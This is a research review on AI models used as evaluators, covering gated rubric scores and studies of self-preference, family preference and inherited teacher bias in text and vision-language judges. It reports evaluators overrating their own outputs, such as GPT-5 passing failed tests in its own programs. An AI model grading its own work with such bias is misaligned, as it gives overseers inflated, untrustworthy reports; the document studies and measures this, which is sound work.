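G is 1 if the answer meets every essential criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has four essential criteria and six detail criteria. Answer A gets all six details right but says that the dripping tap is turned off, which fails an essential criterion, so its G is 0. Answer B gets only three of the details right but meets all the essential criteria, so its G is 1.

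| | Essentials met | Details met | Average over all ten | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 90% | 0% |
| Answer B | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 50% |

With real answers, the gate lowers scores sharply and can change how models rank. GPT-4o met about 49% of all the criteria, but its gated score was 12.6%. Kimi K2.6 met slightly more criteria than GPT-5.5 (78.8% vs. 78.4%), but GPT-5.5 had the higher gated score (55.2% vs. 51.8%).

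The gate also increases the effect of the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator judges each essential criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with four essential criteria passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so nearly one perfect answer in five would score zero. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 as the evaluator instead, three models kept the same order, but their scores rose by about 6 points.

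Wei and colleagues say that gated scores match human preferences better than older captioning benchmarks do. Their scores rank five models in the same order as Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. However, the models differ widely in quality, and a plain average over the criteria also ranks at least four of them in that order. A better test of the gate would have people grade individual answers, including some that are detailed but get one essential fact wrong.

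## Do evaluators favour their own outputs and those of related models?

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from models that share the evaluator's developer, backbone or training data.

Favouritism towards an evaluator's own outputs or those of related models is hard to measure, because an evaluator that prefers its own answers may be right. Suppose an evaluator compares its answers with a weaker model's and picks its own in 90% of pairs. That rate shows no bias if its answers really are better in 90% of pairs, but if they are better in only 70%, it has wrongly picked its own in at least 20% of pairs. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluator, and Lee and colleagues had none when they tested Prometheus-Vision.

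### Answer keys and gold judgements

One solution is to use questions that a program can mark. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programming tasks. Eleven text models answered them, and each then compared its answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers focused on questions that only one of the two models being compared had answered correctly, where the right verdict is known.

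Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Reasoning before the verdict lowered these rates.

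The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 such questions correctly, and when judging, chooses its own answer on all 90 and on eight of the ten it got wrong. Of the 98 times it chooses its own answer, it is right 90 times, or 92%, even though it also chooses its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

Most long answers have no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as the gold judgement. Their measure, the DBG score, is

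DBG = share of comparisons the evaluator awards to itself − share the gold judgements award to it

Qwen2.5 72B, for example, slightly underrated itself against Llama 3.1 70B. It awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons, while the gold judgements gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' judgements without the gold ones would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

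The researchers compared the gold judgements with human judgements on 100 pairs of answers and found 74% agreement. That is enough to detect a large bias, but errors in the gold judgements could easily produce a DBG score of two or three points.

The two studies seem to disagree about how model size affects this bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models defended their mistakes more often, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues found much less bias in larger models, with a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. However, a very weak evaluator can get a high DBG score without favouring itself. If its answers deserve to win 5% of comparisons and it chooses at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 45.

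*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this. Where the evaluator's own answer was the worse of the two being compared, the researchers replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. An evaluator that is merely confused will vote for the two bad answers equally often. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, one of the datasets in *Beyond the Surface*.

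| Size of Qwen2.5 | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over its vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model voted for bad answers about half the time, regardless of who had written them. The 32B model made fewer mistakes, but about half of its remaining votes for bad answers depended on its having written them. With the control, self-preference rises with model size, which agrees with the results on checkable questions.

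Across all their datasets, Roytburg and colleagues found that an average of only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. The share varied widely between models, and for many small ones it fell to zero or below. For Qwen2.5 72B, between 31% and 40% remained on the three checkable tasks, though each of those figures is based on 50 questions or fewer.

### Twelve models grading one another's captions

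Those studies all used text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (April 2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues measured self-preference in VLMs. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions. The same models then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores.

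The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and tabulated the averages, with a row for each model that wrote captions (the generators) and a column for each evaluator. The raw averages are hard to compare because some evaluators score more generously than others and some generators write better captions. DeepSeek-VL2, for example, gave an average score of 0.82, while Molmo gave 0.49.

Their method, Philautia-Eval, removes both differences by standardising the table twice. Standardising a set of numbers means subtracting their average from each one and dividing by their standard deviation:

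z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The researchers first standardise each column, which puts all evaluators on the same scale, and then each row, which removes differences in caption quality. A model's self-preference score is the number where its row meets its own column. A positive score means the model rated its own captions more favourably than the evaluators did on average.

Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell gives the raw score, the value after standardising the columns, and the final value.

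| Captions by | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 1.34 → **0.58** | 0.80 → 0.71 → −1.41 | 0.80 → 1.41 → 0.83 |
| B | 0.70 → −0.27 → −0.30 | 0.80 → 0.71 → **1.35** | 0.70 → −0.71 → −1.05 |
| C | 0.60 → −1.07 → −0.02 | 0.60 → −1.41 → −1.21 | 0.70 → −0.71 → **1.23** |

Evaluator A's scores average 0.733 with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the 0.90 it gives its own captions becomes (0.90 − 0.733) / 0.125 ≈ 1.336. The three values in row A then average 1.153 with a standard deviation of 0.317, so the final value is (1.336 − 1.153) / 0.317 ≈ 0.58.

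In the raw scores, each evaluator rates its own captions exactly 0.10 higher than the other two evaluators do, but their self-preference scores are 0.58, 1.35 and 1.23. Evaluator A spreads its scores more widely than the others, so the same 0.10 difference gives it a lower self-preference score. The method is therefore better at detecting a preference than at measuring its size.

All 12 VLMs had positive self-preference scores, both with and without reference captions. If each sign were a coin toss, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,096 tries. The table gives each model's scores. With 12 evaluators, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.32.

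| Model | With reference captions | Without reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo 7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2 9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
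| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

Reference captions reduced the bias for only four of the models, including GPT-4o, although they might be expected to hold every evaluator to the same standard. Six others, including Gemini and Molmo, had higher bias scores when they received the references.

Koyama and colleagues also tested whether VLMs favour related models. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision are all built on a Qwen language model. Of the 12 scores these four gave one another, nine were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four among the 12 models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors, LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses a component and some training data from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions generated by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model.

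Shared ancestry does not explain every strong preference. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other's captions although they come from different companies. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether their training data overlaps.

### Other evaluators as the yardstick

No person scored these captions. The method compares each evaluator with the other 11, so it cannot detect a bias that all 12 share. If every VLM overrated captions written in a typical VLM style, standardising the rows would remove that error along with the real differences in quality. An evaluator that disagrees with the rest may also be right.

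One unusual evaluator can change how strongly another model appears to favour itself. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a standardised score of −3.25, close to the lowest possible value. Because each row of scores is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this outlier accounted for most of the spread and left the other 11 scores in a narrow band around 0.30. Qwen's score for itself was 0.49, apparently the weakest self-preference in the study. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5 raised it to 0.93.

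Closely bunched scores can also make a small self-preference look large. If 11 evaluators gave a model's captions identical standardised scores and the model rated itself slightly higher, its self-preference score would be the maximum, 3.32. InternVL2.5's 3.02 therefore means that its rating of its own captions stood out clearly from the other evaluators' ratings, but not that it inflated its own scores by a large amount.

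A positive score can also arise when an evaluator repeats its own mistake. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most evaluators scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have favoured its own wording, or it may have misidentified the wood again when it evaluated the caption. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used for text could help to distinguish these explanations, but Koyama and colleagues did not include a similar control.

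### Combining several evaluators

Koyama and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with Pomms, a weighted combination of several evaluators' scores. They added evaluators one at a time and set the weights using 26,382 human ratings from Nebula, a captioning dataset. The version they studied most closely combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2.

Pomms writes no captions, so its bias can only be measured towards the 12 models that do. Without reference captions, its scores ranged from −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision to 0.67 for Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. Its score for InternVL2.5's captions was 0.34, compared with the 3.03 that InternVL2.5 gave itself.

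The next table compares the evaluators' agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, on Nebula and on an older dataset, Flickr8k-Expert. The last column is the overall self-preference score that the researchers report.

| Evaluator | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.561 | 0.615 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.541 | 0.546 | 3.03 |
| Pomms, three models | 0.566 | 0.627 | 0.45 |
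| Pomms, five models | 0.564 | 0.590 | 0.15 |

The five-model version agreed with people about as much as GPT-4o did on Nebula and slightly less on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-model version, with only GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2, did better than GPT-4o on both, so it may be the better choice despite its higher self-preference score.

Some of the reduction is arithmetic, because the self-preference score measures distance from the middle of each row, and a combination of evaluators tends to fall near the middle. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the evaluators share. The researchers picked the five-model version because its score was closest to zero on these same captions, so it may do a little worse on new ones.

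### A benchmark with no detectable self-preference

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), a visual benchmark, gave a very different result. It tested VLMs on things that people infer from a picture or video at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People wrote all 522 questions, along with a reference answer and one or more criteria for each. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

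Claude Opus 5 was the main evaluator. To check for bias, the researchers had evaluators from two other companies grade the same five models. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model graded | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.7 | 40.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
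| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9 | 25.2 | 27.1 |

All three evaluators ranked the models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra gave scores 2.4 points lower on average than the other two, so Guo and colleagues subtracted each evaluator's general strictness or leniency before looking for favouritism. After this adjustment, Terra scored GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the same company, 0.8 points lower than expected. Claude Opus 5 scored itself 0.4 points lower than expected and Claude Fable 5 higher by 1.1 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored Gemini 3.8 Flash higher by 0.4 points.

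One point is about five answers out of 522, and two of the four differences are in the opposite direction to self-preference. The researchers conclude that they found no detectable bias at this resolution, so a small one could still exist. Like Koyama and colleagues, they measured each evaluator against other evaluators, so their method would not detect leniency shared by all three.

The two studies also report their results on different scales. Standardising the figures in this table by column and then by row puts Claude Opus 5's score for Claude Fable 5 at about 1.3, close to the maximum of 1.41 for three evaluators. The same preference is barely noticeable in percentage points. Koyama and colleagues' high scores could also reflect fairly small differences in the original scores. The signs are more informative to compare, as they were all positive in their study and mixed in this one.

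### Family preference on a panel

In *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues studied whether text models favour answers from their own model family. For each of 194 prompts, evaluators from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No evaluator graded its own answers.

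In each comparison, an evaluator divides one unit of support between the two answers. The difference between the support an evaluator gives its own family and the support it gives the other three mostly reflects answer quality, so it is a poor test of family preference. By this measure, Qwen has a strong bias of 16 points and Yi has none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's were the worst.

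The researchers instead held the answers fixed and changed the evaluator. They compared the support each model family's answers received from that family's own evaluator with the support they received from the other three. The lift in the last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Answers by | Support from the same family's evaluator | Average support from the other three | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
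| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

All four families' evaluators now show a preference for their own family, and Yi's is as large as Qwen's. Yi's evaluator divided its support almost equally between its own family and the others, but this still shows a preference because the other evaluators gave Yi's answers so little support.

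This test also relies on other evaluators, but Awuni and colleagues added a human check. Two annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 pairs. Accounting for their verdicts left the family effect almost unchanged. The annotators agreed only moderately, so small differences in quality could remain.

The lifts may be too low because the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the evaluators named a different winner when the order of the answers changed. This happened in 55.4% of pairs and hides any preference in them. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the average lift was 21 points instead of 6.7, although those pairs are not a representative sample. Even with the ties included, 18.5% of verdicts differed from those of a balanced panel when one evaluator on the panel shared a family with one of the two models.

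### Why the results differ

The evaluators in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* were much newer than those in the captioning and panel studies, but two of them still showed self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, eight text models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which answer. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it.

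GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other evaluators did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher, at about 1.04 on average compared with about 2.0 from the other evaluators. That difference is almost as large as it could have been, because no answer can rank higher than 1. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say whose rankings were more accurate.

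The kind of decision probably matters more than the age of the model. Ranking eight medical answers from best to worst leaves a lot of room for the evaluator's preferences. Guo and colleagues' evaluators were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether an answer met criteria that people had written. All three gave the same verdict on 95% of answers, which leaves few cases in which a preference could change the result. Scoring a caption from 0 to 100 is closer to ranking medical answers, even with reference captions, because several captions can suit one picture.

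Other studies of open-ended outputs also found that evaluators favoured their own outputs or those of related models. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), GPT-5 scored its own illustrated teaching material at 81.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored it at about 61%. Gemini scored its own material at 88.8%, while GPT-5 scored Gemini's at 79.6%. A difference in overall strictness cannot explain both gaps, because each model scored its own material higher than the other model did. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four evaluators scored simulated conversations with dissatisfied customers. All four favoured their own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others.

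Evaluators with a narrower task showed little or no preference. In *MemLens* (2026), which tests VLMs' memory over long inputs, a Qwen evaluator was more lenient than a GPT one by 3.0 points on answers from Qwen models and 2.7 points on answers from other models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used evaluators from three companies to decide whether a VLM had given in to a user's mistaken view, and found no systematic favouritism. The corrected text results fit the same pattern. Roytburg and colleagues found that about 1% of the measured self-preference remained on mathematics and 32% on questions that test truthfulness, though more remained on multiple-choice knowledge questions than one would expect.

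Two studies with human scores show no clear preference for related models. In *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test of whether VLMs understand South Asian memes, a Qwen evaluator scored a related model's answers at 3.27, below the 3.80 that people gave them, and it was just as strict with other companies' models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference in scores for open-ended answers in several languages, after subtracting both the human scores and the average bias of unrelated evaluators. *PRIMEAPE* made nearly the same two corrections for pairwise comparisons and found a preference for most pairs of related models. The format may explain part of the difference, since an evaluator that must choose between two close answers can act on a slight preference that would barely change a score.

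Excluding the tested model as an evaluator is not enough to prevent this bias, because models also favour answers from other models made by the same company. Ansari and colleagues included two models from each company and found that, on average, the two ranked their company's answers 1.27 positions higher than other companies' models did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, but combining it with the 1.22 figure separates the two effects. When ranking open-ended answers, a model placed its own about 1.4 positions higher than other companies' models did, and the other model from its company placed them about 1.2 positions higher.

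## Where does self-preference come from, and do written criteria remove it?

An evaluator might favour its own answers because it recognises its own writing, because it prefers any text to which it assigns a high probability, or because a label in the prompt names it as the author. A trained evaluator can also inherit its teacher model's preferences, and so favour answers from the teacher and from other models trained on the teacher's outputs. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, hiding the author's name does not remove an inherited preference. Most experiments on these causes used text-only models, and each result applies to answers about images only if a further condition holds.

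### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

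The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models did so more than 90% of the time. Their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. The pattern also held when a model was trained on articles from one news collection and tested on another.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They measured both as the model's average confidence in its choice, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in general. A model that already leaned towards its own summary on both questions could score higher on both just by becoming more confident. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same linear relationship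 between recognition and preference, which confirms the correlation but does not establish its cause.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found a similar link when nine open text models graded computer programs. When a model identified a program as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failed test as when it graded unrelated models' programs. When it did not identify its own program, the ratio was 0.72. On simple writing instructions, the two ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09.

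Recognition could contribute to self-preference on image tasks only if a VLM can detect its own style in what it wrote about a picture. That is plausible for long descriptions but harder for one-sentence captions, yet all 12 VLMs in Koyama and colleagues' study showed self-preference on such captions. Asking the same VLMs which captions they wrote would be a simple test of recognition.

### Familiar text

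A model may favour its own answers without recognising them, simply because they resemble what it would write. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For an answer *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t))

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. Models usually assign higher probability to their own answers than to other models' answers.

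*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) studied self-preference using Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which users voted between two models' answers. It first measured the bias as a difference in agreement with users. GPT-4 agreed with users in 94% of pairs where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42% where they preferred the other model's. The difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models tested.

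Some of that gap probably comes from mistaken votes. Users voted for GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and for the other answer in only 278. If 5% of all votes were mistakes, about 100 of those 278 would be wrong, and a perfect judge of quality would disagree with them.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six open models chose the more probable answer more often than people did. Within each group, it made little difference whether the evaluator had written one of the answers. This suggests the four models favored text because it was familiar rather than because they had written it. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so this test excludes the model with the strongest bias.

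Later results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the quarter of programs to which each evaluator assigned the highest probability, evaluators still overlooked failed tests in their own programs 1.48 times as often as in unrelated ones. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a related bias in M-Prometheus-14B, a trained text evaluator that compared answers in English and Chinese. Its preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity. Even at the same difference in perplexity, it was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

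With images, familiarity is harder to separate from accuracy. The probability a VLM assigns to "a brown dog" depends on both the picture and the wording, so a description may be probable because it is true. Researchers could isolate familiarity by paraphrasing a caption without changing its facts and checking whether the evaluator's score changes with the caption's perplexity.

### Labels that name the author

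Tapwal and colleagues showed that swapping source labels can reverse a verdict, but their labels distinguished a language model from an older program. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

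When prompts didn't label who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each evaluator's strictness and the quality of the selections, and left out two evaluators that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining difference was 0.003 points. With labels, selections scored 0.43 points higher when attributed to the evaluator than when attributed to another model, and their actual source had no significant effect. For six of the ten evaluators, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, compared with no label.

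Chae and colleagues repeated the test with model-written research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect was smaller on real text, and its direction depended on the criterion.

The researchers argue that familiarity cannot explain much of self-preference, because the models had distinctive preferences for ingredients yet did not favour their own selections when the labels were absent. But the models had not written the sentences, so the selections contained none of their own phrasing and the result is weak evidence about familiarity with wording.

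Authorship labels cannot explain self-preference in tests that hide the author, such as Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings. They matter most when a model revises its own work and the prompt identifies the earlier draft as the model's. Such labels seem likely to affect VLMs too, since there is no obvious reason an image in the prompt would make a VLM ignore them. Developers can avoid this effect by leaving the label out.

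### Inheritance from a teacher

The most important cause of self-preference in trained evaluators is their teacher model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after a bias in which an evaluator overrates a model because that model learned from data written by the evaluator or a closely related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B were then trained on each set of answers. These student models started from versions without instruction training, so they had not already learned to answer from another model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers in pairs on two sets of questions.

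The preference leakage score measures how much more often each evaluator chooses its own student than the rival evaluator chooses that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the evaluator and 40% when Gemini is. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the 50% average, or 20% of that average. The score is the mean of this percentage and the same percentage for Gemini and its student. In this example, both are 20%, so the score is 20%.

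For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. The score only compares evaluators with each other, so it can't be used to tell which of them judged the students more accurately.

The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. The next table gives results for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

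| How the evaluator is related to the source of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the evaluator's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row shows that a preference can persist through an extra round of training. One Mistral model was trained on GPT-4o's answers and another on the first model's answers, and GPT-4o still favoured the second model.

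Evaluators do not seem to favor their students' answers because they recognize them. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, the evaluators did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%.

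A trained evaluator is usually another model's student rather than its teacher. Prometheus-Vision learned to grade from GPT-4V and then graded GPT-4V's answers. LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and many of the VLMs it might grade also learned from GPT models. The definition of preference leakage covers these cases, but in the main experiments the evaluator was always the graded model's teacher or a related model, never one that had learned to grade from that teacher.

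Li and colleagues also used only text, and the vision studies described so far do not show where self-preference comes from. Lee and colleagues did not settle why Prometheus-Vision scored GPT-4V highest, and Koyama and colleagues did not test whether changing a model's training would change its preferences.

Leakage would carry over to images only if students keep their teacher's style when they write about pictures and the evaluator gives that style some weight over the picture itself. The second condition seems easy to meet, because evaluators often accept fluent but false descriptions. A shared teacher could also pass on its misreadings of images. If GPT-4V often misread a certain kind of chart, the student and the evaluator might both learn the mistake, and the evaluator would then approve it.

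A direct test would be to train two evaluators on the same images and answers, one with GPT-4o's labels and one with Gemini's. Both would then grade VLMs trained on data from each of those two models, and comparing the grades with human scores would show which VLMs each evaluator overrated.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

If an evaluator favours an answer because of its general style, specific questions might leave less room for that preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 text models that graded their own answers and one another's. The models only had to decide whether an answer met each criterion.

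Programs supplied the correct verdicts on two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval contains writing instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The third benchmark, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations with criteria written by people, including subjective ones about tone. There, the majority verdict of five of the models served as the correct one.

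One study counted how often an evaluator passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. It then divided the rate for the evaluator's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Evaluator | Code: own | Code: unrelated | Code: ratio | Health: own | Health: unrelated | Health: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
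| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 38.0% | 34.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.1 |

Perfectly objective criteria did not remove the bias. On code, 10 of the 12 evaluators had a ratio above 1. On the writing instructions, 11 did, but their ratios were small (1.03 to 1.47) and only two were statistically significant.

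GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate evaluator on code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, of which it wrongly passed 128. Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any evaluator to detect. To allow for this, the researchers looked at tests that GPT-5's program and Claude Sonnet's had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program. This comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-5 made the same mistake about what a problem required when it wrote the program and when it graded it.

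The results on subjective medical criteria were mixed, with six ratios above 1 and five below. The differences can still affect a leaderboard. After adjusting for general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than the majority verdict did, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The bias also varied by theme. In conversations about emergency referrals, for example, grading its own answer roughly doubled an evaluator's odds of being too generous, compared with conversations that had no assigned theme.

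Pombal and colleagues tested whether splitting the judgement into criteria reduces self-preference by giving nine open models the same writing instructions in different formats. Self-preference was much stronger when an evaluator compared two answers directly than when it checked each answer against criteria. But asking for a single score, the fraction of criteria an answer met, produced about as little bias as checking the criteria separately, and judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than judging them all in one prompt. The main benefit therefore came from grading each answer on its own.

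Written criteria may work better against self-preference when the evaluator also has a correct answer. Guo and colleagues found no detectable self-preference under that condition, whereas Pombal and colleagues' evaluators had to work out for themselves whether a program would pass a test. A VLM checking "names every object on the desk" against a photograph has a similar problem, because it can misread the photograph the same way it did when it wrote the output. Guo and colleagues' result would carry over only if someone established the facts of the image beforehand.

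### Changing the prompt

Sometimes a judge has to compare answers, for example when two long answers are both acceptable and the user wants the better one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce bias in such comparisons. They had 20 text models answer 100 questions, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the answers from 0 to 10, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good.

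They measured bias on equal pairs, counting a choice only when the model made it in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer, minus a baseline, which is the share in which it chose a given other model's answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points, so it tended to choose other models' answers. Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were close to neutral.

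Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result contrasts with its ratio of 1.8 on code, which suggests that self-preference can change direction with the task or the measure. Measured self-preference also depends on whose scores are used to decide which answers are equally good. If GPT-5 and Gemini underrated a model's answers, that model would appear to favour itself whenever it judged its own answers correctly.

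Yang and colleagues then instructed four strongly biased models to compare the answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. The bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking for general reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it slightly.

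It's unclear whether the method makes the models less accurate. The researchers report that the four models could still identify the better answer in clearly unequal pairs about as well as before, but they give no figures. Testing on such pairs also wouldn't show a loss of accuracy on closer ones. The method requires more computation, and it's uncertain how the models reached their decisions. The paper describes a majority vote over the five qualities, but its prompt asks for a final decision on overall quality and allows only a single letter as output.

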